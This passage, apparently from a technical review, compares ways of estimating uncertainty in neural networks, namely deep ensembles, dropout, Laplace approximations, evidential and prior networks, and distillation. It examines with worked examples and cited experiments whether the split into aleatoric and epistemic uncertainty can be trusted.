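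Other last-layer variants have the same limitation. A variational Bayesian last layer (VBLL) learns a distribution over the last layer's weights during training and computes the prediction in one pass. A last-layer ensemble puts several output layers on one network. The layers receive the same features and train on the same batches, so they may converge to nearly the same function.

| Method | Training | Prediction |
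|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble, M = 5 | 5 runs | 5 passes |
| Monte Carlo dropout, S = 50 | 1 run | 50 passes |
| Laplace over all weights, 50 draws | 1 run, plus the second derivatives | 50 passes |
| Last-layer Laplace or VBLL | About 1 run | About 1 pass |
| Last-layer ensemble | About 1 run | About 1 pass |

Dropout takes less computation to train than an ensemble of five models, but with 50 passes it takes ten times as much per prediction. For a system that makes millions of predictions, the ensemble may take less computation overall.

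### Why the models disagree

Two trained models can differ because of random choices in training (the initial weights and the order of the data), because they learned from different samples, or because they belong to different model classes. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, separate the first two with the law of total variance. Let f be the model's mean prediction for an input and D the training sample. Then

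Var(f) = E[Var(f | D)] + Var(E[f | D]).

The first term is the variance due to random choices on a fixed sample, and the second is the variance due to the sample.

Suppose training on one sample with two different seeds (the numbers that fix the random choices) gives predictions of 10 and 12, and training on another sample gives 13 and 15. The variance of the predictions within each sample is 1. The averages for the two samples are 11 and 14, which have a variance of 2.25, so the total variance is 3.25. A deep ensemble trained on either sample would give an EU of 1.

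The omission is clearest for models without random choices. Fitting a straight line to three points by least squares gives the same line for every seed. An ensemble of a hundred such fits has an EU of zero, although three more points from the same source could give a very different line.

| Method | Random choices in training | Training sample | Model class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | Varies | Fixed | Fixed |
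| Bootstrapped ensemble | Varies | Varies by resampling | Fixed |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed |
| Laplace | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed |
| Last-layer ensemble | Varies in the last layer only | Fixed | Fixed |
| Ensemble of different architectures | Varies | Fixed | Varies within the chosen list |

Each member of a bootstrapped ensemble trains on examples drawn with replacement from the dataset. A draw as large as the dataset contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, so each member learns from less information than the builder has.

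A Bayesian could object that the sample is known, so there is no reason to vary it. Dropout and the Laplace approximation are meant to follow this view, since they vary the weights over values that remain plausible given the sample. In simple problems the two approaches agree. With n observations of noise variance σ² and a flat prior, the posterior variance of the mean is σ²/n, which is also the variance of the sample average over repeated samples. A good posterior therefore accounts for the limits of the sample without resampling. An ordinary ensemble neither resamples the data nor draws its weights from a posterior. Gillis and Trappenberg describe a modification, the anchored ensemble, which pulls each member towards its own random draw from the prior and approximates a posterior under restrictive conditions.

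These methods account for uncertainty about the model class only if the builder includes several classes. Including them can matter a lot, since most of the variance in the *Challenger* example came from the choice of variables.

The relevant variance also depends on what the builder deploys. Averaging five networks cuts the variance due to seeds to a fifth but leaves the variance due to the sample unchanged. With the figures above, the average would have a variance of 0.2 + 2.25 = 2.45 over repeated samples and seeds. The ensemble's reported EU of 1 therefore measures only the seed variance, most of which averaging removes, and omits the 2.25 due to the sample.

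### Comparing the spread with repeated training

Jiménez and colleagues measured the missing variance by training many networks on many samples. Their first task was synthetic, with one input x between 0 and 1. The true curve oscillates quickly at small x, where the data have almost no noise, and is smooth at large x, where the data are noisy. They drew 20 datasets, trained ten networks on each, and used the variance of all 200 predictions as a reference.

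Their second task was to predict the logarithm of the duration of New York taxi trips. They divided about 1.2 million trips into 100 separate subsets and trained five networks on each. They then applied the standard methods to 1% of the data, the size of one subset. The table gives the average EU on the test inputs. The reference value for the taxi task follows from the differences they report.

| Method | Synthetic data, 500 points | Taxi data |
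|---|---|---|
| Repeated training (reference) | 0.013 | 0.0129 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.004 | 0.0083 |
| Bootstrapped ensemble | 0.003 | 0.0082 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.008 | 0.0106 |
| Laplace | 0.487 | 0.0137 |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 0.378 | 0.1148 |

The deep ensemble's variance estimate was about a third of the reference variance on the synthetic data and about two thirds on the taxi data, where it was too low for roughly 70% to 80% of the test trips. The taxi estimate is closer to 0.0096, the part of the reference variance due to seeds, as expected from an ensemble trained on a fixed sample.

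Jiménez and colleagues state that all the methods they evaluated fall below the reference, but their averages don't support this for Laplace or Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. On the synthetic data, both were at least about 30 times too high. The settings may partly explain these errors. The Laplace run assumed a noise level of 2, above the true noise everywhere, which allows the weights to vary more. For the taxi data, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo used only 100 draws, and the Laplace network was much smaller than the others. These results show that a posterior approximation can be badly wrong under particular settings, but they are a poor basis for ranking the methods.

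The sample's share of the variance may also be smaller than the paper suggests. On the taxi data it is 0.0129 − 0.0096 = 0.0033. But each subset's average comes from only five networks, so about a fifth of the seed variance, or 0.002, counts as sample variance unless it is subtracted, and the paper describes no such correction. Subtracting it would leave little more than 0.001, which would also help explain why resampling the data didn't raise the bootstrapped ensemble's EU. Seeds seem to have been the main source of disagreement here, where each subset had 12,067 trips. Someone with only a few hundred examples has more reason to worry about the sample.

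### How many models

A small ensemble gives only a rough estimate, even of the variance due to seeds. Dividing by M underestimates this variance by a fraction 1/M on average, because the models' predictions lie closer to their own average than to the true mean. For the five means of 9 to 13, dividing by M gives 2, while dividing by M − 1 gives 2.5. Mutual information is too low by nearly the same fraction when the models differ only slightly, because it is then roughly proportional to the variance.

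Dividing by M − 1 removes the shortfall in the variance estimate s², but not its random error. If the means are roughly normal with true variance V, then (M − 1)s²/V approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with M − 1 degrees of freedom. That distribution has variance 2(M − 1), so the relative standard error of s² is about √(2/(M − 1)).

| M | Shortfall when dividing by M | Relative error of the variance | Largest possible mutual information |
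|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 141% | 1 bit |
| 5 | 20% | 71% | 2.32 bits |
| 10 | 10% | 47% | 3.32 bits |
| 20 | 5% | 32% | 4.32 bits |
| 100 | 1% | 14% | 6.64 bits |

With five models and a true variance of 2.5, 95% of ensembles would give an estimate between 0.3 and 7.0. With 20 models, the range would be 1.2 to 4.3. If two inputs have the same true EU and their errors are independent, five models will give one input an estimated EU at least 9.6 times the other's in about one pair in twenty. A builder with five models therefore shouldn't rely heavily on the estimated EU of a single input. Reducing the relative error to 10% would take about 200 models.

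The last column is the limit of log₂ M bits from the previous section. It hardly matters for a yes/no label, where mutual information can't exceed 1 bit anyway. With 1,000 classes, the limit is 9.97 bits for an unrestricted Q but only 2.32 bits for five models. Five models reach their limit when each gives probability 1 to a different class, so an input with five plausible classes can get the same score as one with hundreds. A threshold in bits also has to change when the builder adds models.

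Extra dropout passes take less compute than extra networks, and 50 passes reduce the relative error in the estimated dropout variance to about 20%. More passes make this estimate more precise, but they don't bring the dropout variance any closer to the builder's actual uncertainty.

### Errors that all the models share

Adding models doesn't reduce an error they all share. If the networks miss the true mean by 3 on average and their predictions have a variance of 2, the expected squared error of their average is 9 + 2/M. That is 9.4 for five networks and 9.02 for a hundred. The variance between the networks stays near 2 and doesn't include the 9 that comes from the shared error.

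Shared errors arise when the model class can't represent the true relationship. Jiménez and colleagues consider this the lesser problem for large neural networks, which can approximate almost any function. They worry more about bias from limited data and from regularisation, meaning any way of restraining a network during training, such as penalising large weights or stopping early.

Regularisation can reduce the spread while increasing the error. Suppose we estimate a mean from four observations with a noise variance of 4. The sample average has a variance of 4/4 = 1 and no bias. Multiplying it by 0.8, as a penalty on large values would, lowers the variance to 0.64. If the true mean is 1, the bias is 0.2, and the expected squared error falls from 1 to 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. If the true mean is 10, the bias is 2, and the error rises to 4.64. The variance is 0.64 in both cases, so we can't tell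 from the spread whether the penalty reduced or increased the error.

In the synthetic experiment, the ensemble's average prediction missed the oscillations at small x. Its epistemic uncertainty (EU) was low there, and it estimated substantial noise where there was almost none. The error went into aleatoric uncertainty (AU), as described earlier for learned variances. Jiménez and colleagues add that β-NLL, the modified loss meant to improve the fit of the mean, doesn't prevent this, because any error left in the mean still goes into the variance.

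They also report that the bias was often larger than the estimated EU. Their figures compare a deviation with a variance, so one has to square the deviation first. For the deep ensemble with 500 training points, the average deviation of 0.100 becomes 0.010, which is still more than the EU of 0.004. However, the 200 reference networks had an average deviation of only 0.044, or 0.002 when squared, and a variance of 0.013. Part of the ensemble's deviation was therefore probably chance rather than shared bias. Squaring an average also understates a bias that is concentrated in one region, as it is here. The experiment is good evidence that bias can exceed the variance in some regions, but not that it does so overall.

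The split can't include the bias, because bias is the one term in Alamri and colleagues' decomposition that requires the true probabilities. *Can we trust our models?* (2026) accepts that bias prevents anyone from estimating epistemic uncertainty globally, but argues that second-order predictions can still be trusted locally if their epistemic uncertainty is calibrated. It also argues that the spread of a model calibrated in this way cannot encode bias. This limits the original criticism but doesn't remove it, since a builder can't tell from the spread whether the model is calibrated.

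Jiménez and colleagues recommend checking for bias on held-out data and treating EU as a lower bound on the uncertainty that could be reduced. The second recommendation is reasonable for deep ensembles, but the Laplace and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo results show that it isn't safe for every method. The check for bias can fail if it uses only squared error. In the earlier example, the networks all miss by 3 and learn a noise variance of 10 instead of 1. Their held-out squared error also averages 10, so the total predicted variance looks right. The bias shows up in the average signed error, which over 100 similar held-out inputs will be close to 3 in size, with a standard error of only 0.1.

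### A choice by budget

The benefit of extra models depends on the task. In the 2026 *probly* benchmark, Hofman and colleagues tested methods on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, using the same type of network throughout. A single ordinary network was highly competitive when the system could decline to answer the most uncertain inputs, but deep ensembles did clearly better on images very unlike the training data.

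Hofman and colleagues tested methods for choosing which images to label. They started with 1,000 labelled photographs from CIFAR-10 and added 1,000 in each of nine rounds. Deep ensembles clearly outperformed a single network that selected the images where its two highest class probabilities were closest (margin selection). But an ensemble that selected images at random matched that network, so most of the advantage came from better predictions rather than better uncertainty estimates. VBLL came close to the ensembles with only one network. On two tabular datasets, no method beat the single network with margin selection.

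A builder who only needs to withhold doubtful predictions can therefore start with one network and its ordinary class probabilities. If the network already exists and retraining would take too much compute, last-layer Laplace can add an EU estimate with little extra computation. It is a weak choice for detecting unfamiliar inputs, where Gillis and Trappenberg rate it near or below the simplest baseline.

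If only one new training run is possible, VBLL is worth trying first, since it also needs only one pass per prediction. Dropout makes sense if the network already uses it and the system can handle the repeated passes. On the taxi data, dropout's average EU was closer to the reference than the deep ensemble's, but this average doesn't show that its EU was accurate for individual trips.

If there is enough compute for five training runs and decisions will depend on EU, a deep ensemble is the best-supported choice. Gillis and Trappenberg rate it highest overall among the methods that work by sampling or combining models, though much of the evidence dates from 2019 and 2020. They also warn that its advantage shrinks once the individual networks are well calibrated, and they recommend comparing methods at equal compute. A fair test would therefore include one larger network trained with as much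 compute as the five combined.

Gillis and Trappenberg report diminishing returns beyond five networks. More seeds still make sense if the system relies on the epistemic uncertainty of individual inputs, where using 20 networks cut the relative error from 71% to 32%. Otherwise, it is probably more useful to train the extra networks with different architectures or, if data are scarce, on resampled training sets, because changing only the seed leaves both the architecture and the training set fixed.

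## Getting a second-order distribution from a single network

An ensemble of five networks takes five passes per prediction, but a single network can supply Q in one pass by outputting the parameters of a second-order distribution, such as a Dirichlet. For a yes/no label, the Dirichlet has two parameters and is called a beta distribution. The split is easy to compute from this output, but the meaning of the distribution's spread is much less clear because the training data contain labels, not probabilities.

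### Data, distributional and model uncertainty

Malinin and Gales (2018), in *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks*, distinguish three sources of uncertainty. Data uncertainty is noise in the label, and model uncertainty is doubt about the network's weights. Distributional uncertainty arises when an input comes from a different source than the training data. With T for the class probabilities, W for the weights and D for the training data, they write the prediction as

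P(y | x, D) = ∫∫ P(y | T) p(T | x, W) p(W | D) dT dW,

where the three factors stand for data, distributional and model uncertainty, in that order. For a yes/no label, applying the law of total variance twice, as in the oil-price example, gives

Var(Y) = E[T(1 − T)] + E[Var(T | W)] + Var(E[T | W]).

Suppose two equally weighted networks output Beta(8, 2) and Beta(2, 3) for the same input. These distributions have means of 0.8 and 0.4, and the earlier Dirichlet formulas give their variances.

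| | Data | Distributional | Model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(8, 2) alone | 0.145 | 0.015 | – | 0.160 |
| Beta(2, 3) alone | 0.200 | 0.040 | – | 0.240 |
| Both networks | 0.173 | 0.027 | 0.040 | 0.240 |

The model term is the variance of the two means, 0.2² = 0.040, and it can't be computed from one network. Someone who trained only the first network would report a total of 0.160 and wouldn't know that a second training run would give 0.4 instead of 0.8. Malinin and Gales deliberately drop the model term. They replace the distribution over weights with a single estimate, assuming this is good enough with suitable regularisation and enough data.

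The distributional and model terms are both epistemic in the sense used so far, since both concern which first-order prediction is correct. The literature uses the word less consistently. Malinin and Gales use "epistemic" only for the model term in their 2018 paper, but treat it as another name for the distributional term in their 2019 paper.

### Three ways to train the network

Malinin and Gales propose a prior network, which is trained on both ordinary and OOD examples. For an ordinary example of class k, the target is a Dirichlet with a large parameter for class k and small ones for the others. For an OOD example, the target is the flat Dirichlet, whose parameters are all 1. Training minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the network's output and these targets.

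This divergence is not symmetric, and its direction matters. *Reverse KL-Divergence Training of Prior Networks* (Malinin and Gales, 2019) sets the target parameter for the correct class to β + 1, with β chosen by hand, for example 100. Suppose half of the labels for similar inputs are "yes" and half are "no". The targets are then Beta(101, 1) and Beta(1, 101). In the original direction, the output has to cover both targets, and the best single beta distribution is about Beta(0.21, 0.21). Its epistemic share is 70%, even though the uncertainty comes entirely from label noise. In the reverse direction, the best output has the average of the target parameters, Beta(51, 51), and an epistemic share of 1%. On CIFAR-10, the error rate was 7.5% with the reverse direction, 14.7% with the original direction and 8.0% with an ordinary network.

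Prior networks need out-of-distribution training examples that resemble the unfamiliar inputs the system will later receive. Nobody has a representative sample of all unfamiliar inputs, so practitioners usually substitute another dataset.

Evidential networks, which Sensoy and colleagues introduced in 2018, do without OOD examples. The network outputs a non-negative amount of evidence e_k for each class, and the Dirichlet parameter is e_k + 1. Davies, Cerutti and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge from Uncertainty in Evidential Deep Learning*, give the loss for one example with label y as

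−log(α_y/s) + λ · KL(adjusted Dirichlet ‖ flat Dirichlet),

where α_y is the parameter of the correct class and s the precision. The adjusted Dirichlet is the network's output after removing the evidence for the correct class, so the penalty applies only to misleading evidence. If the output is (18, 1, 1) and the label is class 1, the adjusted distribution is flat and the penalty is zero. If the label is class 2, the penalty is about 3.3λ.

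Davies and colleagues argue that this penalty mixes up aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, and a short calculation supports them. Suppose an input gets the labels "yes" and "no" equally often. The first term of the loss is smallest for any output with a mean of 0.5. The penalty is zero for both labels only if the network outputs no evidence for either class. The best output is therefore Beta(1, 1), whatever the value of λ and however many such inputs the training data contain. If an input always gets the label "yes", the network can output evidence for "yes" without any penalty. Low evidence under this loss can therefore mean that an input is familiar but has noisy labels.

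The experiments used text and image datasets. In some text tasks, such as classifying reviews by sentiment, the Dirichlet's precision alone predicted the class about as accurately as the network did. If the precision measures unfamiliarity, it should carry little information about the class. The effect was weak or absent in networks trained with out-of-distribution examples.

Posterior networks compute the evidence from a density model, a model of how common each kind of input is. *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (Shen, Ryu and colleagues, 2024) gives the evidence for class k as the number of training examples of that class times the density of the input's features among them. With 1,000 X-rays showing pneumonia and a density of 0.05, the evidence is 50. With a density of 0.00001, it is 0.01, and if the other class has similarly little evidence,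 the Dirichlet is almost flat. A density has to integrate to 1, so it can't be high everywhere, whereas a network that outputs the Dirichlet's parameters directly may give any values on unfamiliar inputs.

But the density describes the network's features, not the input itself, so posterior networks, like last-layer Laplace, can miss an unusual input whose features resemble those of the training data. Shen and colleagues also found that these density models may perform poorly even with a moderate number of features.

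### Evidential regression

For numerical predictions, Amini, Schwarting and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Evidential Regression*, train a network to output four numbers, γ, v, α and β. They describe a distribution over the mean μ and variance σ² of a normal distribution. Given σ², the mean is normal with centre γ and variance σ²/v. The variance σ² follows an inverse-gamma distribution with parameters α and β. The split is then

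AU = E[σ²] = β/(α − 1), EU = Var(μ) = β/(v(α − 1)), so EU/AU = 1/v.

The parameter v is a pseudo-count, the number of imaginary observations behind the estimate of the mean. With γ = 11, v = 2, α = 3 and β = 8, AU is 4, EU is 2 and TU is 6, the same as for the five models with means of 9 to 13.

The training loss is the negative log-likelihood of the outcome under the averaged prediction, plus a penalty of λ|y − γ|(2v + α), which discourages evidence where the prediction is wrong. The averaged prediction is a Student's t distribution, which resembles a normal distribution but has heavier tails. It depends on v and β only through β(1 + v)/v, so many pairs of v and β give exactly the same prediction, as Meinert, Gawlikowski and Lavin (2022) point out in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression*.

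| v | β | AU | EU | TU | Factor 2v + α in the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 11 | 5.5 | 0.5 | 6 | 25 |
| 2 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 7 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 6 | 3.4 |

All four rows have γ = 11 and α = 3. Each outcome has the same probability under every row, so no set of outcomes can be evidence for one row over another. Only the penalty differs, and it is lowest as v approaches zero and the whole variance counts as epistemic.

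Amini and colleagues compared their method with dropout and ensembles on nine tabular datasets. Its log-likelihood matched or beat theirs within the margin of error, and a prediction took about 1 millisecond, compared with 3 to 4 for an ensemble of five networks. These are good results for the total uncertainty, but they are no evidence that the method splits it correctly into aleatoric and epistemic parts, since all the rows above would have the same log-likelihood.

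In practice, v doesn't fall to zero. Meinert and colleagues trained 50 networks on 1,000 points from the curve y = x³, with noise of standard deviation 3. The networks' estimate of the aleatoric standard deviation never rose much above 0.7, although the width of the t distribution was close to the correct 3. They also tracked v during training. The penalty pushes v down in proportion to the error, so v drops furthest where the early errors are largest, and this effect weakens as the fit improves. The final v therefore reflects how quickly the network learned each part of the curve. Meinert and colleagues conclude that only relative differences in EU are informative, and propose using the width of the t distribution for AU and 1/√v as a score for EU.

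Even the relative differences can mislead when the noise varies, because noisy points also produce large errors, which lower v. Dividing the error in the penalty by the width of the t distribution reduced this effect in their experiment.

### Why labels cannot set the spread

The problem with v is a special case of a more general one. Suppose 70% of the labels for some input are "yes", and the network is flexible enough to output any Q. There are two ways to score Q against a label.

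One is to compute the loss for each first-order prediction and average over Q. With squared error for a yes/no label, the expected result is

0.21 + (m − 0.7)² + Var(T),

where m is the mean of Q. Any spread adds to the loss, so the best Q puts all its mass on 0.7. The same holds for every proper scoring rule. An average can't be lower than the smallest value it averages over, and the smallest expected loss belongs to the true probability.

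The other way is to average the predictions first and apply the loss to the result. Every Q with the same average then has the same loss.

| Q | EU | Expected loss, averaged over Q | Expected loss of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(0.7, 0.3) | 0.105 | 0.315 | 0.21 |
| Beta(7, 3) | 0.019 | 0.229 | 0.21 |
| Beta(70, 30) | 0.002 | 0.212 | 0.21 |
| All mass on 0.7 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

Neither column depends on whether the network has seen ten labeled examples or ten million, although ten should leave much more doubt about whether 0.7 is correct. The labels thus determine the mean of Q but not its spread, which must come from another source.

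*Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues, 2024) proves versions of both results for class labels, numbers and counts. Counts are a partial exception. If the outcome follows a Poisson distribution and Q is a gamma distribution over its rate, no two gamma distributions have the same average prediction, so the data determine a single Q. But this is the Q whose average prediction best fits the spread of the counts, and that spread need not be related to the amount of data.

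### What the penalty decides

Current methods keep Q from collapsing to a single point by adding a penalty that pulls it towards a flat distribution. Let η_k be the true probability of class k, and suppose training minimises the log loss averaged over Q, plus λ times the divergence of Q from the flat Dirichlet. The best Q then has a density proportional to the product over k of T_k^(η_k/λ), so it is a Dirichlet with parameters 1 + η_k/λ, as Shen and colleagues show.

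| λ | Best Q when 70% of labels are "yes" | Precision | EU/TU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Beta(8, 4) | 12 | 7.7% |
| 0.01 | Beta(71, 31) | 102 | 1.0% |
| 0.001 | Beta(701, 301) | 1,002 | 0.1% |

A Bayesian who starts from the flat distribution and sees N labels of this input, 70% of them "yes", ends up with Beta(1 + 0.7N, 1 + 0.3N). The penalised loss gives the same formula with 1/λ in place of N, so the builder in effect chooses the sample size by choosing λ. Setting λ to 1/N would match the actual sample size if the data consisted of a single input repeated N times. In a real dataset, some inputs have thousands of close neighbours and others have none, so no single value of λ is right for all of them.

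Shen and colleagues prove that the loss for posterior networks and the reverse-direction loss for prior networks, with β = 1/λ on ordinary examples, both have this same optimum. At the optimum, every familiar input has the same precision, so EU is the same fraction of TU for all of them. Ranking familiar inputs by the variance-based EU therefore gives the same order as ranking them by TU.

If a smaller λ multiplied all the Beta parameters in the two-network example by ten, the networks would output Beta(80, 20) and Beta(20, 30). In the three-part split, the distributional term would fall from 0.027 to 0.003, and the data term would rise from 0.173 to 0.197. The model term would stay at 0.040 because it depends only on the means. Someone who trains several evidential networks can therefore still use the disagreement between their means, with the same cautions as for any ensemble.

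Jürgens and colleagues describe the penalty as an uncertainty budget. Minimising a loss with a penalty is equivalent to minimising the loss alone under a limit on the penalised quantity, here the certainty of Q summed over the training examples. The value of λ fixes this total, and the network can only distribute it among the examples. What they formally prove is weaker than this description suggests. For any source of data, there is some λ and some input for which Q differs from the distribution one would get by repeating the training on new samples. A well-chosen λ might still come close, but the builder can't identify it from the labels.

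### Whether a better loss could exist

These arguments concern particular losses. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) ask whether any loss can do for second-order predictions what a proper scoring rule does for ordinary ones. Suppose a learner's true belief is Q, and the loss compares its report with a single label. As with the expected loss of an action earlier, the expected loss of a report depends only on the average of Q. Beta(7, 3) and Beta(70, 30) both have mean 0.7, so learners with these two beliefs face the same expected loss for every report. If a report is uniquely best for one learner, it is also uniquely best for the other. Since their honest reports differ, no loss on single labels can make honest reporting the only best choice for both.

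Bengs and colleagues make the stronger claim that, under certain conditions, an honest report can't even tie for best. Their first theorem on classification, in the January 2023 version, seems too strong. Squared error applied to the mean of the report meets the theorem's conditions for a yes/no label, yet under this loss an honest report ties for best with every other report that has the same mean. A network can't learn the spread from a loss that allows such a tie, so the theorem's apparent error doesn't make the losses in question suitable for learning it.

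They attribute the result to the loss, which compares a distribution over probabilities with a label when it would need to compare it with observed probabilities. They conclude that learning such a distribution has to be Bayesian and needs a prior, which then influences the reported uncertainty.

The argument assumes only one label per input. Pairs of labels for the same input carry information about the spread, as in the example of inputs A and B, but ordinary training sets rarely contain such pairs.

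### What happened in experiments

The proofs describe the best possible output, but training might stop well before reaching it. Jürgens and colleagues tested this on an artificial yes/no problem. The input x lay between 0 and 0.5, and the probability of "yes" was 0.5 + 0.4 sin(2πx). They trained an ordinary network on each of 100 fresh samples to measure how much its predictions varied from sample to sample. They compared this variation with the beta distributions that evidential networks of the same design produced from one sample.

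When the loss was averaged over Q without a penalty, the beta distributions were almost single points for sample sizes of 100, 500 and 1,000. A penalty with λ = 0.01 widened them, but they still differed substantially from the reference, particularly for x above 0.5, where there was no training data. Varying λ between 0 and 0.5 didn't noticeably improve the match. In a longer experiment with 40 runs on the same 1,000 points, the parameters were still growing after 15,000 passes through the data. When the loss was applied to the mean, the parameters varied widely from run to run, as one would expect if the data don't determine them.

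The collapse to a point and the variation between runs are visible even without a reference based on repeated samples, which a Bayesian might object to.

Shen and colleagues tested on real images whether EU falls as the training set grows, which should be the easiest test to pass. They trained several of these methods on samples of different sizes and measured average mutual information on held-out images. Accuracy improved with more data, but mutual information stayed nearly constant. The reported aleatoric uncertainty also changed with λ, even though the label noise stayed the same.

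### Where the scores are still useful

The outputs can still be useful, because many applications only need to know which of two inputs is more uncertain, and an arbitrary scale doesn't affect that. *Uncertainty Quantification and Propagation in Atomistic Machine Learning* (2024) describes how Soleimany and colleagues applied evidential regression to molecular properties. The uncertainty estimates helped them train with fewer examples and guide a search for antibiotics. Such a search can succeed with a good ranking, even if the EU values don't match actual variances.

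Shen and colleagues suggest interpreting these networks as OOD detectors. One existing kind of detector, the energy-based model, is a classifier trained so that the sum of its exponentiated class scores is large on ordinary inputs and small on OOD examples. A prior network's precision plays the same role. With ten classes and λ = 0.0001, its target is 10,010 for ordinary inputs and 10 for OOD examples.

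This reading fits the reported results on CIFAR-10 with four OOD datasets. Among the values of λ tested, from 0.1 down to 0.0001, smaller ones always gave better detection. At λ = 0.0001, the epistemic share at the optimum is about 0.01% for every familiar input, whatever the size of the training set. The split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty therefore doesn't describe the data at the setting that works best for detection.

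The reading explains less when training includes no OOD examples, because the loss then doesn't constrain the precision for unfamiliar inputs. Jürgens and colleagues suspect that the precision roughly estimates density in feature space, but they call for more research. In their comparisons, Shen and colleagues found that neither OOD examples nor density models gave a clear advantage, and that prior networks were sensitive to architecture.

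### Variants that keep the same kind of loss

The proof applies to any new method that doesn't change what the network learns from, even if the method uses a different distribution or penalty. *Uncertainty Regularized Evidential Regression* (2024), for example, adds a regulariser but computes AU and EU from the same four parameters, so a pseudo-count v still sets their ratio. The flexible Dirichlet in *Uncertainty Estimation by Flexible Evidential Deep Learning* (2025) helps when there is a target shape to fit, but when the network has only labels to learn from, a richer family only adds more distributions with the same mean.

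Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis (2026) acknowledge the difficulty in *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model*. Their model predicts clicks on search results as the probability that a user looks at a position on the page times the probability that the item there is attractive. The network outputs a beta distribution for each item's attractiveness, and the model has another for the probability that a user looks at each position. They train the model by maximising the likelihood of the logged clicks, averaged over these distributions.

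Their data include many displays of the same item, but this repetition doesn't reveal the spread. Suppose users looked at an item 100 times and clicked on it 30 times. The average of T³⁰(1 − T)⁷⁰ over Q is largest when all of Q sits at 0.3, so a single point again minimises the loss. Repeated labels of one item only help to estimate that item's click rate. Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis prove the corresponding result for their full model and accept that, in theory, training won't find an appropriate shape. They keep the method as a heuristic, citing Meinert and colleagues, and report that it captures epistemic uncertainty on unseen data in their experiments, which may be true but doesn't answer the proof.

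### Distillation

Distillation supplies the second-order information that Bengs and colleagues found missing from the data, by giving the network probabilities to learn from instead of labels. The builder trains several models and records their class probabilities for each training input. A single network then learns to output the Dirichlet distribution under which those probabilities are most likely. Malinin and Gales had already noted in 2019 that the original direction of the divergence is a sensible criterion if samples from the correct second-order distribution are available for every input.

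The recorded probabilities can come from an ensemble or from dropout. Shen and colleagues propose a bootstrap version, in which each model trains on a different random subset of the data. They tested how well networks detected OOD images, using CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with four OOD datasets for each, and how well they rejected images they would misclassify. Networks distilled from ensembles and from the bootstrap did better than those trained on labels alone, most clearly on CIFAR-100. The bootstrap version's epistemic uncertainty also fell as the training set grew, as it should, which was not true of the earlier methods.

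The distilled network can only be as good as the models it copies, so its uncertainty won't reflect an error they all share. It also loses any feature of the spread of their predictions that a Dirichlet can't represent. For input B, where the models output 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, the best-fitting beta distribution is about Beta(0.65, 0.65). Its variance is 0.109, so the distilled network would give about a third less EU than the 0.16 of the original models. A more flexible distribution would be useful here.

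Another limit is that the version Shen and colleagues describe fits the distilled network to the models' outputs on the training inputs, where the models largely agree. The network therefore has to extrapolate to an unfamiliar input, such as a photograph of a plant, and may miss strong disagreement among the original models. The good detection results suggest that this extrapolation often works on image datasets, but they don't guarantee it for other data.

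Distillation from five models takes six training runs but only one pass per prediction, so it suits a system that makes many predictions and whose builder can do the six runs once. A builder limited to one training run can use a prior or evidential network as a detector, with a threshold chosen on held-out data, but shouldn't report the network's epistemic share or use that share to decide whether to collect more data.

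## Testing whether the split can be trusted

A builder can check total uncertainty (TU) against ordinary labels. If a classifier gives "yes" an average probability of 0.5 on a thousand inputs, about five hundred of the labels should be "yes". A classifier whose probabilities match the observed frequencies is calibrated. The split of TU into aleatoric uncertainty (AU) and epistemic uncertainty (EU) is harder to check.

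*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) illustrates why the split is hard to test, using a model that predicts from an X-ray whether a bone needs a cast. Suppose the model outputs 50% for a large group of scans. Every scan may be ambiguous, so that doctors would split evenly over each one. Or half of the scans may clearly need a cast and half clearly not, and the model can't tell them apart. The uncertainty is entirely aleatoric in the first case and entirely epistemic in the second, but with one label per scan, both cases produce the same even mix of labels.

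Testing the split therefore requires information beyond a single label for each input. The cheapest way to get it is to alter the training data and retrain the model. Collecting a second label for each input costs more, and collecting dozens costs more still.

### Whether the two terms move separately

Retraining a model on altered data shows how each variance term responds to the change. In a simple case, where the true probability of "yes" is p and the training data contain n labels for inputs of this kind, the variance of the label should be p(1 − p), and the variance from estimating p should be about p(1 − p)/n.

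| Training data, p = 0.9 | AU | EU |
|---|---|---|
| 100 labels | 0.09 | 0.0009 |
| 50 labels | 0.09 | 0.0018 |
| 100 labels, a random 10% of them flipped | 0.148 | 0.0015 |

Removing training data should raise epistemic uncertainty (EU) without changing aleatoric uncertainty (AU). Flipping labels should raise AU, but it also raises EU by the same factor, because noisy labels provide less information. A rise in EU after adding label noise therefore doesn't mean the split is wrong, as long as the ratio of EU to AU stays the same.

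In the earlier experiments by Wimmer and colleagues and by Shen and colleagues, the two terms mostly didn't respond to the amount of data as they should. Hofman and colleagues show a better result in their work on *probly*, though as an illustration on one data stream rather than a benchmark. They used a random forest that learns continuously from the stream. When the inputs abruptly moved to a new region, EU rose briefly and then fell as the forest learned, while AU stayed high because the labels there were noisy.

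In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, the largest study of the question, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) applied the entropy split to twelve methods that supply a Q, using the same type of network for all of them. For each method, they ranked the ImageNet validation images by AU and by EU and computed the rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orders are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. It was between 0.78 and 0.99 for all twelve methods. On CIFAR-10 it was at least 0.93 for eleven of them.

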